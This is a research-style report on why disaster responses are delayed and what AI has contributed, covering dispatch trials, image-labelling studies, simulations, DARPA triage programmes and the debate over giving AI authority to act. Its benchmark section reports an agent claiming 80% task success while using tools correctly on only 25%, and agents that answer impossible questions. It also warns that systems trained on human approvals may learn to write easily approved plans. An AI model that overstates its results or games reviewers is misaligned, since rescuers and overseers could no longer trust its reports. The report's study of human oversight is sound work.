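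The largest collection, the Australian *Analysis of inquiry recommendations on natural hazards and disaster risk reduction* (Dance, McNeilly Smith and colleagues, 2025), sorted 4,833 recommendations from 348 inquiries. *Pre-hospital care delays in trauma-related mass casualty incidents* (Alruqi, Althobiani and colleagues, 2026) instead surveyed 225 paramedics, doctors and other responders in 54 countries about what had delayed care.

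| Study | Material | Coordination | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donahue and Tuohy | Reports on 8 emergencies | Leadership in all 8, communications in 5 | Resource management in all 8, logistics in 6 |
| Savoia and colleagues | 91 public health reports | 376 statements on warnings, information sharing and coordination | Not coded separately |
| Dance and colleagues | 4,833 recommendations | 355 on emergency agencies and their authority | 19 on equipment and consumables |
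| Alruqi and colleagues | 225 responders | 84% blamed poor communication | 54% blamed inadequate equipment |

The studies found that coordination problems are common, but none measured how much delay they caused. In the survey, responders could agree with as many causes as they liked, and 80% also blamed geography. In low- and middle-income countries, 75% blamed inadequate equipment, compared with 46% in high-income countries. The reviews of disease outbreaks under the 7-1-7 target similarly found that shortages were a much smaller problem in Thailand than across a wider group of countries.

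### Why the counts can mislead

Emergencies that go badly attract more reviews than those that go well. Unless reviewers compare the two, a problem common to both can look like the cause of failure. *The shootings in Oslo and Utøya island July 22, 2011*, a commentary on the medical response to two attacks in Norway, notes that every well-reported major incident has had communication problems. It adds that the effect of these problems on patients in Norway was unclear.

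Suppose 100 emergency responses go well and 100 go badly, and communication problems occur in 90 of the good ones and 95 of the bad ones. The chance that a response with communication problems went badly is then 95 in 185, or 51%, which is hardly more than the 50% chance for all 200 responses.

Reviews that record successes as well as failures give a more mixed picture of coordination. *Factors influencing the pre-hospital management of civilian burn mass casualty incidents*, a review of published accounts, counts seven mentions of satisfactory coordination or allocation and nine of unsatisfactory coordination or allocation. For communication between agencies, it counts one satisfactory mention and ten in which communication was unsatisfactory or missing. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews* lists good coordination between partners among the greatest strengths in health emergencies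 from 2016 to 2019, and the lack of a unified command system among the main challenges.

Hindsight also makes sharing the right information look easier than it was. On 11 September, fire chiefs in New York received a correct warning that the towers might collapse, but also a false report of a third plane. A reviewer knows which message mattered, while the chiefs had to pick it out from many others. The reviewer may therefore blame poor communication for a delay that better communication would not have prevented.

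Many agencies review themselves or choose their own reviewers. Donahue and Tuohy report that fear of punishment makes agencies leave out details, and that separate reports on the same incident can conflict, as the reviews of the Eaton fire did. Reviews could therefore overstate or understate coordination problems. "Poor coordination" is a convenient finding because reviewers can report it without blaming anyone in particular, but an agency that wants a bigger budget has a reason to stress shortages.

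The questions reviewers ask also affect what they recommend. Dance and colleagues describe an Australian parliamentary inquiry into who should do disaster work, including how much the armed forces and volunteers could take on. The inquiry was largely about staffing, yet 90% of its recommendations fell under "agency organisation" or "responsibility". The most common category in the database, with 841 recommendations, is "doctrine, standards and reform". At least 32 of those came from an inquiry into how insurers handled flood claims, and most of the 32 concerned the industry's code of practice.

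Reviewers often don't record the times that would show how long each problem lasted. *Retrospective charts for reporting, analysing, and evaluating disaster emergency response* examined the forms and guidelines that reviewers use. Those documents contained 393 items on incident command, more than on any other kind of action, but only 171 items in total were for recording a time.

### What counts as coordination?

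Researchers have not agreed on what coordination is. Boin and Bynander (2015) argue that nobody can fairly assess how well agencies coordinated in a crisis without a shared body of knowledge about coordination. One definition, cited by Wolbers (2017), is the integration of work when tasks depend on one another and the situation is uncertain, which covers almost everything that happens in a disaster.

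Broad categories make the problem worse. *Lessons learned from terror attacks* sorts 616 lessons into 15 categories, and the most frequent is "tactics/organisation/logistics", which could include both a missing ambulance and an unclear order. Savoia and colleagues coded statements about poor use of the command system, and 68% of them concerned a need for training. One analyst could count that as a coordination problem and another as a shortage of trained staff.

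Mistaken judgments are also easy to classify as "command" problems. The delay at Uvalde began with an error of judgment, although better coordination might have corrected it sooner.

The term "coordination delay" is therefore more useful if it covers only information delay and authority delay. That definition includes the two-hour absence of Manchester's firefighters but excludes the lack of a test for Bundibugyo virus in Ituri.

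### Does better coordination require stronger command?

When reviewers find that agencies worked at cross purposes, they often recommend a clearer chain of command. The American sociologists E. L. Quarantelli and Russell Dynes argued for decades that this is often the wrong remedy. In 1963 they helped found the Disaster Research Center, which sent researchers to study how people and organisations behaved in disasters.

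*Community emergency planning* (Dynes, 1994) traces the preference for central command to military planning for an enemy attack. Planners assumed that a disaster would cause chaos and that only command and control could end it. Field researchers found instead that families, neighbours, firms and public agencies mostly kept working and adapted what they already did. Dynes therefore wanted planners to treat these groups as a resource rather than a problem to control, and to help them cooperate.

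The evacuation of Lower Manhattan by water on 11 September supports this view. Ferries, tugs and other boats carried several hundred thousand people to safety. There was no plan for an evacuation that large, and although the Coast Guard helped direct it, boat crews worked out much of it among themselves. If they had waited for a central commander to assign each boat, many people would have left later.

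Improvised help can also get in the way. Donahue and Tuohy quote a report from Arlington County, Virginia, home of the Pentagon, which found that uninvited responders made command harder and put others in more danger. Volunteers may bring useful skills but no food, fuel or radios, and commanders have no easy way to check their qualifications.

The main alternative to both chaos and rigid control is the Incident Command System (ICS), which California's fire services developed in the 1970s and the US government later adopted nationally. It puts one commander, or a small joint group, over separate sections for jobs such as operations, planning and logistics. *Combining structural forms in the search for policy tools* (Moynihan, 2008) describes it as a network of organisations under a hierarchy. On this view, many independent groups do the work, as Dynes argues, but someone still has to settle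 conflicts between them.

Moynihan's *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* finds that the incident command system succeeds only under certain conditions. It worked well for forest fires, where crews have long used it, but seemingly failed after Katrina. A fire chief who worked in New Orleans told Donahue and Tuohy that there was a command post every couple of blocks but nothing to connect them. The people in command had not agreed on how to work together.

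Moynihan also observes that no review of Katrina questioned whether ICS was the right approach. Reviewers who take ICS for granted will blame every failure on people not applying it properly. They may be right, since many responders had little training in it, but their reports cannot count as evidence that ICS works.

Both sides think coordination matters, so they disagree less than they first seem to. The sociologists' case is strongest when many people can help without getting in one another's way, as with the boats. It is weaker when responders compete for the same ambulances or one group needs another's permission to enter a dangerous area.

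### Comparing similar events

A better test would compare similar emergencies that differed mainly in how well agencies coordinated. *Systematic reporting to improve the emergency medical response to major incidents* makes a rough comparison of this kind, using eight reports written to a standard template. Responses were faster in the three countries that had a single phone number for police, fire and ambulance. That fits the idea that coordination saves time, but eight incidents are too few to separate the effect of the phone number from differences in distance, type of incident and wealth.

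The Pentagon and the World Trade Center differed in much more than coordination, as did Uganda and DR Congo, which weakens both comparisons.

Researchers can also look at whether a known problem goes away after agencies try to fix it. *Application of quality indicators and critical lessons learned assessment* checked how well lessons from earlier attacks worked in the rescue response to a later one. Seven worked as intended. Responders applied three others without success: communicating, dividing the scene into zones, and exchanging tactics between services. This suggests that coordination problems are unusually hard to fix, though the evidence comes from a single response. In *Learning lessons and implementing recommendations*, Eburn warns against assuming that a new disaster proves the old lessons were ignored, because nobody has systematic data on how many recommendations governments carried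 out.

Other studies estimate how many lives earlier action would save. In 2005 Simmons and Sutter estimated that tornadoes killed about 45% fewer people than expected once the US National Weather Service had installed Doppler radar in an area. Researchers at Columbia University estimated that more than 30,000 fewer Americans would have died of COVID-19 by early May 2020 if the same control measures had begun a week earlier. These estimates are good reasons to think that time matters, but they don't show that coordination causes most of the delay. The radar saved lives by improving sensing and warnings, and the COVID-19 model does not explain why the measures began when they did.

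### Two different claims

The evidence that individual reaction time rarely limits the speed of disaster response is much stronger than the evidence that coordination usually does. People often combine these two claims, but the first can be true without the second.

We can test the first claim by assuming that each official in a disaster decided as soon as the information was available, then working out how much sooner people would have been warned or helped. This test doesn't require us to agree on what caused the rest of the delay. An instant decision would have saved at most seven minutes at the Hawaii centre in 2004, about a minute in the North Tower and a day in DR Congo. Exceptions include earthquakes, Hawaii's false alert and part of the 21.5 hours that New Orleans spent drafting its evacuation order.

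This evidence is also limited because the timelines come from famous disasters rather than a random sample, and it can be hard to tell a slow decision from a reluctant one. The claim is also only about speed. In Altadena and Uvalde, a commander with better judgment might have saved a lot of time without thinking any faster.

The second claim requires us to divide the rest of the delay among its causes. Suppose a response loses 100 minutes in sequence: 5 to reaction time, 35 to coordination, 30 to a shortage of vehicles and 30 to residents checking the warning. Reaction time is clearly not the limiting factor. Coordination is the largest single cause, but it accounts for only about a third of the delay. If the vehicles were instead already on their way while the agencies argued, settling the argument sooner might save no time.

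The evidence shows that coordination delay is common and sometimes decisive, as it was for Manchester's fire crews, but not that coordination is usually what limits the speed of a response. In the outbreak reviews, investigators classed a minority of the bottlenecks as coordination problems. To settle the question, researchers would have to time every step in a large sample of emergencies, including those that went well, and work out which steps held up the others. None of the studies that reviewed many reports has done that.

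## What has AI contributed to emergency response so far?

Studies of AI in emergencies also tend to leave out how long each step takes. Most test whether a system gives the right answer, and few measure whether anyone gets help sooner. The evidence is fairly good for narrow tasks such as forecasting and mapping, but much weaker for decisions about what to do.

### Which tasks suit AI

The European Commission's emergency coordination centre asked Europe's science academies what AI can and can't do in a crisis. The academies replied in December 2025 through SAPEA, the body they use to advise the Commission, with *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management*. Eight experts completed the review in less than six months.

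The review concludes that AI does best at standardised tasks with plenty of data, which are typical of frequent disasters such as floods and wildfires. These tasks include early warning, assessing damage from satellite images and sorting social media posts. AI is less suited to new or highly varied situations, problems with little training data, and moral choices and trade-offs. A flood model that works in one river basin may fail in another. A satellite image can show how far the water has spread, but not how many people are trapped without safe drinking water.

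By this standard, AI is suited to forecasting hurricanes and to searching for outbreak reports, as BEACON does, but not to deciding whether to evacuate St. Bernard Parish before Katrina, when an order meant shutting down three refineries.

SAPEA's review describes satellite image analysis and weather forecasting as established uses of AI, and agents that support decisions as experimental. SAPEA also holds that AI should support human judgement rather than replace it, and warns against overconfidence in AI output. The review lists this among its "deliberate positioning choices", so it is a starting assumption rather than a finding. The review is therefore weaker evidence on who should make the final decision than on which tasks AI handles well, where it is useful.

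The Commission's chief scientific advisers later added that having AI tools must not replace inclusive decision-making, according to UCP Knowledge Network's *Responsible AI for Disaster Management*. In the same interview, the review's chair, Tina Comes, warns that Europe often depends on technology from elsewhere that could suddenly become unavailable. The US National Weather Service had a similar problem in April 2025, when it stopped issuing AI translations of its forecasts and warnings because a contract had lapsed. It resumed them within weeks.

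### Tools already in use

Emergency services and aid groups already use AI for some of the work that supports decisions. Some American emergency call centres use AI voice systems to answer their non-emergency lines. After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, Microsoft researchers used AI to find damaged buildings in satellite images of Mandalay.

*Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, describes an older example. After an earthquake in Pakistan, a system called AIDR sorted Twitter messages. People labelled a small sample, and the software learned from it to classify the rest. It scored 80%, which means that, given one message that belonged in a category and one that did not, it would rank the first higher about four times in five. It also needed people to keep labelling messages, and they got tired.

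A damage map or a sorted list of messages speeds up a response only if someone acts on it. Agencies' use of these tools is therefore not evidence that help arrived sooner.

### Software on the emergency line

A trial in Copenhagen tested whether people act on AI advice in real emergencies. From September 2018 to December 2019, software analyzed calls to the emergency number. Every second, it estimated the probability that the patient's heart had stopped, based on the words spoken so far. If the dispatcher recognizes this early, they can tell the caller how to start resuscitation before the ambulance arrives.

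In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021), Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues randomly divided the calls that the software flagged as possible cardiac arrests. For half of them, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. For the rest, the software recorded the alert without showing it. The main analysis covered 654 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests.

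| | Alert hidden | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 336 | 318 |
| Dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave resuscitation instructions | 61.9% | 64.8% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Yet across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. When dispatchers could see the alert, it came about 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest themselves.

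One interpretation is that people were the bottleneck. In 22 calls, the dispatcher did not recognise the cardiac arrest even though a correct alert was on the screen. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have missed none of the 318 cardiac arrests.

The other explanation, that the advice was hard to use, is more convincing because more than four in five alerts were false. A dispatcher who ignored one was usually right. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool also gave no reasons for its predictions. Dispatchers could therefore judge an alert only by listening to the caller, as they were already doing.

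Sending an ambulance for every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and required 1,519 more dispatches, or about 28 for each additional arrest caught. Total dispatches would have risen by only 2.7%, which a city with ambulances to spare might accept. The false alarms alone are therefore not enough to decide whether the software should have sent ambulances itself.

The trial also had little room to show a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests in the analysis. Even recognising every arrest would have added only 9.5 points. The result therefore can't rule out a small improvement.

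More recent evidence is inconclusive. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review from late 2025, reports that dispatchers still miss up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first call. It describes clear potential for AI and cites an analysis of 108,607 past calls, also from Copenhagen. Such an analysis can show that software would have spotted a cardiac arrest, but not that a dispatcher would have acted on the alert. Speech recognition and language models have improved greatly since 2018, so a system built today would probably raise fewer false alarms.

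People can also trust AI too much, especially when they are in a hurry. Domfeh and Dancy describe experiments in which participants shown incorrect AI predictions disagreed with them 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds to decide, and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. Time pressure is the main argument for giving AI more authority, but it also makes people worse at catching AI's mistakes.

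### Labelling messages and damage photos

*Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025), a study from Cranfield University in England, makes a stronger case for autonomy. Its system was right 88% of the time, compared with 63% for people with experience of disasters, which the paper reports as 39% greater accuracy.

Each test scenario had up to five steps. In the first three, the participant or the system used tweets and photos from disasters in 2017 to decide whether a post was informative, what kind of need or damage it showed, and how severe the damage was. In the last two, they assessed building damage in a satellite image and a drone image. At each step, one program gave every possible answer a confidence score, and another used the scores to choose an answer or request more data. The participants did the task on a website without seeing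 the scores.

Of the 61 participants, 30 were volunteers, 19 were disaster victims and only 12 were stakeholders, the study's term for people involved in rescue or relief operations. The stakeholders did little better than the others, at 65%.

The scoring may have favoured the software because Dcruz and colleagues merged some damage categories to simplify the task. Minor damage counted as "major damage" in satellite images but as "no damage" in drone images. A program trained on thousands of these labels learns the rule, but a person may never notice it. Simply choosing the answer with the highest confidence score was right 82% of the time, so most of the software's advantage over people came from the image and text classifiers rather than the decision-making program.

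Some of the study's results also conflict. The study reported an average score of 1.4, but it also reported that the system earned the top score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios, which would make the average at least 4.6 on the study's scale.

The study is reasonable evidence that software can label disaster images and messages consistently, which helps when thousands arrive at once. But its participants did not have to decide which building to search first or whether to send a crew into danger.

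### A simulated chemical spill

*Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (Melih, Singh and colleagues, 2025) directly compares different degrees of autonomy. In the simulation, a team has 60 minutes to contain several chemical spills in a city and limit casualties. The researchers recruited six experts, who worked in teams of three, and built five AI agents. They averaged the results over 20 runs of each arrangement.

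| Arrangement | Casualties | Minutes to contain a spill | Resources sent wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 185 | 55 | 8% |
| AI only | 240 | 24 | 43% |
| AI writes a plan and the commander accepts or rejects it | 113 | 42 | 19% |
| People and AI share tasks, and people can override the AI | 32 | 30 | 5% |

The AI agents working alone were the fastest, but their responses had the most casualties because they often sent resources to the wrong place. The mixed team of people and AI did best, and its AI agents shared the work throughout instead of presenting a finished plan for approval. If this is right, asking a busy commander to approve or reject a complete plan wastes much of what people and AI can offer.

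However, these numbers are too weak to rely on. Melih and colleagues designed both the simulation and the arrangement that performed best in it. If their six experts filled every human role, each would have played about 30 rounds and come to know the scenario well. The text calls one results figure a "placeholder". The six authors list six different universities but all give email addresses at the same domain.

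### Copying a medic's priorities

Triage can involve the kind of moral choice that SAPEA considers a poor fit for AI. DARPA (2022), the US Defense Department's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment to study decisions with no agreed right answer. The programme therefore measures how closely an AI system's choices match those of a particular person.

Researchers first work out that person's priorities. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes written triage scenes with multiple-choice decisions, each designed to test one trait, such as willingness to take risks. Kitware, a company in the programme, explains in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that a language model rates how strongly each option reflects the traits. A simple formula then picks the option closest to the person's profile.

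In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief is more seriously injured than the person who tried to stop the theft. An AI system set to give weight to moral merit treats the other person first. The triage methods START and Ten Second Triage would not, because they consider only the patient's condition. An AI system that accurately copies a medic's decisions can therefore copy preferences a health service would reject.

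McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them probably combat medics. Participants tended to trust AI systems whose choices resembled their own, but the match explained only about 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to either a matched system or a standard one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time, which met the programme's target. Both options were AI systems, so the result does not show whether participants would rather have made the decisions themselves. The trust results also do not show whether patients would have survived or been treated sooner.

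British researchers ran a similar trial with military medics in October 2025, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 account from Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. The medics judged whether they would delegate to another "medic", and learned only afterwards that it was an AI system. The account gives no results.

### Robots that look for the injured

DARPA's Triage Challenge comes closer to measuring what matters in a mass-casualty incident. Teams send in drones and ground robots to find and assess casualties, and in 2025 the robots also worked with medics (DARPA, 2025). For the final in November 2026, DARPA based half of the score on how quickly and accurately machines located and triaged casualties, 20% on how many of the severely injured the medics treated in time, and 30% on choosing whom to evacuate first.

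*DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) reports that a University of Maryland team won the challenge with drones and four-legged robots. In September, XPRIZE (2026) named the winners of an $11 million wildfire competition that included a track for autonomous response. These contests show which system did best under the organisers' rules. A real bombing or wildfire could be much harder, and the medics or fire crews might not have trained with the machines.

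### Agents that read satellite images

AI is well suited to mapping damage, but it is less reliable when a language model has to run the whole job as an agent, finding satellite images, using a series of mapping tools and reporting a result, such as the number of flooded buildings. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) re-examined twelve benchmark studies of these agents.

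One benchmark covers 45 disasters and compares agents with a sequence of steps prepared by experts. The best of five agents was 7 percentage points less accurate than the expert sequence on tasks that needed two or three steps, and 56 points less accurate on tasks that needed 11 or more.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If mistakes at each step are independent and the agent never corrects them:

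*chance of a correct result = (chance of getting one step right)^(number of steps)*

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete three steps correctly 86% of the time and 11 steps 57% of the time. With 99% accuracy per step, it would complete 11 steps correctly 90% of the time. Modest improvements in a model can therefore make a big difference on long tasks.

Giving three agents the correct order of tools raised their accuracy by only 1 to 4 points, so planning was not the main difficulty. The most common type of error was feeding the wrong map layer into the next tool. On another benchmark, one system reported success on 80% of tasks but used its tools correctly on only 25%. A rescue team would have had no easy way to spot a mistake in one of that system's maps.

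Some agents also fail to reject questions that can't be answered, for instance because clouds hide the flooded area. On one benchmark, the model that did best on solvable tasks rejected only 17% of the impossible ones, while another model rejected 90%. Angelidis and colleagues argue that ability and honesty are separate qualities, but their comparisons cover only 8 to 11 models each, too few to rule out a moderate link between the two.

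They describe five levels of autonomy. At the first level, an agent finds images and answers simple questions. At the second, it drafts a map for an analyst to edit. At the third, it runs a longer job with checkpoints. At the fourth, it produces a finished map for approval, and at the fifth, it acts without approval. They conclude that the evidence supports only the first two levels, except for low-risk jobs such as screening images for cloud.

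Many of the models in these benchmarks, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are much older than today's best, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do. Gaps in the benchmarks are another reason for caution. Only one of the twelve repeated its runs, three included unanswerable questions, and none checked whether an agent's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Giving a newer model more autonomy might be justified, but high scores on most of these tests would not be enough to show that.

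Angelidis and colleagues propose replaying past emergencies, giving the agent the requests and images that analysts had at the time and comparing its maps with those the analysts delivered. A replay would also record how long the agent took to produce each map, which would show whether rescuers would have had a usable one sooner. Agents that pass would then work alongside analysts in live emergencies without releasing their results. No one has published either kind of test for these agents.

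## Would an AI with authority to act have saved the lost time?

Without live tests of that kind, the case for giving AI authority to act in emergencies rests mainly on speed. Supporters say that crises develop faster than people can follow, that waiting for approval wastes time, and that the people who approve soon stop understanding what they approve. Past disasters offer a partial test of this argument.

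### The case for autonomy

Scotti di Uccio (2025), in *AI and Human-Machine Teaming in Civil Emergencies*, argues that crises now escalate faster than human responders can react. A wildfire can spread faster than people can assess it, and a cyberattack on several utilities can create more problems than any team can track. He runs a Belgian security firm, so he has a commercial interest in this view. He also places the main delay before the decision, in observing the event and making sense of the data, and he wants emergency managers to keep final authority. His argument therefore supports better sensing and analysis more than it supports letting AI act on its own.

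Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, go further in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, an essay on high-intensity war. The title refers to a television comedy in which two workers fall behind a conveyor belt and start hiding the chocolates they can't wrap. Hill and Gerras expect officers who have to approve a machine's recommendations to fall behind in a similar way, with some recommendations going out of date before the officers reach them. To clear the backlog, officers would approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without scrutiny or change the system's settings without permission. The machine would then make the decisions in practice, while the organisation believed that a person did. They conclude that weapons able to decide without human approval are probably inevitable.

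People may also get worse at reviewing an AI's plans the more of them they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes people who receive so many requests for permission that they stop paying attention to them. They also lose the skill to spot mistakes, because the machine does the work that used to keep them in practice. If developers train the system on people's approvals, it may learn to write plans that are easy to approve. Much of the paper's evidence on AI agents comes from programming rather than emergencies, but emergency managers have even fewer chances to practise than programmers, because disasters are rare.

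Some responders in recent disasters did face a steady stream of requests. Between 1 and 2 a.m. during the Eaton fire, the operations chief in Altadena received a request to respond to another burning building about every two minutes. In the 2025 flood in Kerr County, Texas, two dispatchers handled the emergency calls and radio traffic.

### Replacing the official with an instant decider

The argument against autonomy is that a decision is only one step in the response. If nobody can see the fire, or the buses have no drivers, deciding faster changes little.

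One way to test this is to revisit each case and replace the official with a decision-maker who decides instantly but has the same information, powers and equipment. The figures below come from this report's own analysis of the published timelines, and each is an upper limit.

| Decision | Most time saved | What would still have stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 tsunami: first bulletin | 7 minutes | No sea-level data, and no contacts in India, Sri Lanka or the Maldives |
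| Hurricane Katrina: mandatory evacuation order | 21.5 hours | Too few buses and drivers, and no shelters outside the city |
| Eaton fire: order for west Altadena | 42 minutes, or 67 if the decider also sends the alert | Commanders could not see the fire |
| Kerr County flood: local phone alert | 1 minute, or 39 if the decider also sends the alert | Nobody had asked for an alert before 4:22 a.m. |
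| 2026 Ebola outbreak: declaration | 1 day | The local laboratory's test could not detect the virus |

An evacuation order 67 minutes earlier would have given residents of west Altadena 175 minutes to leave before the main fire front arrived, instead of 108. The extra time would have mattered most at a retirement community two blocks west of the avenue. Citygate Associates reports that responders began evacuating it at 4 a.m. and needed several hours because they had to bring residents with limited mobility down flights of stairs. But an order at 2:18 a.m. would still have come more than an hour after a deputy reported a burning house in the area.

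In Kerr County, a sergeant approved the request for an alert after one minute, but the alert did not go out for about another 40 minutes (The Texas Tribune, 2025). *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* (Texas Public Radio, 2025) reports that the sheriff said it went out at 5:01 and that the dispatchers were overwhelmed. KSAT (2025) found no record of any alert before 5:34. Software that sent the alert as soon as the sergeant approved it would have saved almost all of this time while leaving the decision to the sergeant.

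Reacting instantly to the news would not have helped much in 2004 either. NOAA records that at 7:32 p.m. the Hawaii centre e-mailed tsunami scientists that a destructive tsunami had crossed the ocean, citing a Reuters story posted 20 minutes earlier. A machine monitoring the news could have sent that e-mail at 7:12, but that was still almost two and a half hours after the waves struck Sri Lanka.

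Instant decisions might have made things worse in the 2026 Ebola outbreak, because an AI that relied on the 20 negative results from Bunia would have ruled out Ebola immediately.

Katrina is the strongest case for a faster decision, because an AI that decided instantly could have issued the mandatory evacuation order at noon on Saturday. The extra 21.5 hours would have been enough for three more bus trips out of the city, assuming each round trip took six hours. If the 100 bus drivers who volunteered had each carried 40 passengers per trip, they could have taken out 12,000 of the more than 70,000 people who stayed. But the city also needed somewhere to take them, and the drivers would have had to work almost without rest.

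The test favours the human side in one respect. It assumes the decision-maker has no more power, information or equipment than the official had, but advocates of autonomy want to increase all three.

### Could delegation remove authority delay?

Fear of the consequences can also delay officials who have the authority to act. Thai forecasters feared the blame for a false alarm in 2004, and before Katrina the mayor of New Orleans worried about lawsuits. A machine has no career to protect, and if Thailand had let one issue a tsunami warning whenever an earthquake passed a certain magnitude, people on the coast might have had up to an hour's notice.

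But a government has to define a power before it can delegate it to a machine. Los Angeles County's review called its alert practices "outdated, unclear and contradictory", according to LAist's *LA County report on Eaton and Palisades fires finds failings*. The county would first have to settle who may order evacuations. Once it had, a duty officer could use the power too. The machine would have the advantage of not hesitating. That matters in a case like Thailand's but would have mattered less in Altadena, where commanders believed they had the authority.

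Delegation also does not remove liability. A hotel that lost money because of a needless evacuation could still sue the city, the software company or both. Managers who can veto the system's decisions may also become less willing to do so. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini note in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (2026) that someone who overrules a system can expect personal blame if this turns out badly, while someone who follows bad advice can blame the system.

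Evacuations also depend on people's cooperation, since officials rarely remove anyone by force. Alabama's governor at the time of Katrina, Bob Riley, had faced criticism for evacuating too many people before an earlier storm. He says in *A Failure of Initiative* that he involves local officials because an evacuation "won't work if you don't". Mississippi's governor, Haley Barbour, could have overruled the counties but left the orders to them because they were closer to the situation. Both men also had a political reason to share responsibility, so their views are weak evidence of how the public would respond to a machine. People who receive an automatic earthquake alert only have to take cover for a minute or so, and it is unclear whether people would leave home for days on an order that no official had endorsed.

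### Could one shared system remove information delay?

Giving a single system every agency's reports could save much more time than making the decision instantly. In Altadena, acting on the deputy's 12:55 a.m. report of a burning house would have brought the order forward by two and a half hours, and acting on the radio calls that began at 10:22 p.m. would have brought it forward by about five. In Manchester, such a system could have alerted fire and ambulance commanders as soon as police declared Operation Plato, instead of an hour and a half later.

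The system would still have had to interpret conflicting reports. At 12:54 a.m., one minute before the deputy's report from west Altadena, crews in the field said the fire was still pushing east and asked for more resources there. Downed power lines were also starting fires across the area. At 1:18, a radio report said the fire had slowed at its far eastern end. In hindsight, the reports fit a fire moving west, but at the time they were also consistent with a fire moving east with scattered fires behind it.

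Agencies that share one system could also all make the same mistakes. Every laboratory using the same Ebola test as the one in Bunia would have missed Bundibugyo virus, and MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) describes that test as the local test most widely used in past outbreaks. If three agencies each miss 20% of threats and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same threat only 0.8% of the time. A shared system that misses 5% is much better than any one agency, but it misses about six times as many threats as the three agencies together. In practice, agencies' mistakes are not fully independent, and one agency may notice a threat without telling the others, so the shared system could still do better. But separate judgment helped in Altadena, where sheriff's deputies began evacuating streets before the command post considered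 an evacuation order.

Scotti di Uccio also warns that attackers could feed false alarms or corrupted sensor readings into such a system. He proposes using several specialised AI systems instead of a central one, so that the others keep working if one fails. This would not help much if they all relied on the same faulty data.

A shared system does not need authority to act, either. It could gather the reports and leave the decision to the commander.

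### Could AI move the buses?

AI that controlled vehicles and supplies could have saved the most time after Katrina. A system with the authority to order and pay for buses as soon as FEMA agreed to send them could have saved more than a day, as could a clerk with a telephone and the same authority.

Control over supplies helps less when there are none to spare or nobody can deliver them. Self-driving buses could have replaced the drivers who refused to enter New Orleans, if the roads were passable. WHO reported that armed conflict made it hard to transport samples safely during the Ebola outbreak in Ituri.

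Moving resources to one emergency can take them from another. On the night of the Manchester bombing, a system could have sent more ambulances by cancelling other calls, but some of the patients on those calls might have been having heart attacks. People would need to agree beforehand on who should wait and who would answer to the families if the choice proved wrong.

### The time it takes to check a machine

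Supporters of AI often propose that the machine should do the analysis quickly so that people have longer to decide. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that this works for nuclear early warning, where less than 30 minutes typically pass between a missile's launch and its impact. Someone has to verify the machine's output, and this could take as long as the machine saved:

*time saved = time people need for the analysis − (machine's time + time people need to check its output)*

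If people take 20 minutes to do an analysis and a machine takes one, an eight-minute check of the machine's result leaves a saving of 11 minutes. With a 25-minute check, the process takes six minutes longer than it would without the machine.

Amoroso and colleagues give several reasons why checking can take a long time. An officer cannot tell from a good average test score whether today's alarm is real. The system may also make errors that a person never would, and its reasoning may be hard to follow. Their argument is strongest when a false alarm could be catastrophic, and weaker when people can quickly confirm the result another way, such as by looking at a tide gauge.

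It also matters how often a check catches a mistake. Checking is worthwhile when:

*chance of an error × chance the reviewer catches it × harm from acting on it > harm from waiting*

Suppose a wrong order would do 100 units of harm, the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and waiting for a reviewer to check an order does 3 units of harm. A reviewer who catches half the errors prevents 5 units of harm per order on average, which is more than the delay causes. A tired reviewer who catches one error in five prevents only 2, so letting the AI act without the check would do less harm.

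This is why Hill and Gerras can draw a different conclusion than Amoroso and colleagues do from the same press reports about Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to select bombing targets in Gaza. In the reports, which rely on anonymous sources, officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target. Hill and Gerras conclude that the human reviewers only added delay. Amoroso and colleagues blame commanders who rewarded officers for approving more targets, and they want the military to slow down. If the time pressure comes from the organisation rather than the emergency, the organisation can remove it.

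Mitchell and colleagues would also keep the reviewers and improve their work. They suggest that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's, that organisations plant known errors to find out who is still paying attention, and that systems ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgment. Recording a judgment first takes time that a dispatcher may not have, and planted errors are safer in drills than in real emergencies. But asking for fewer approvals would save both time and attention.

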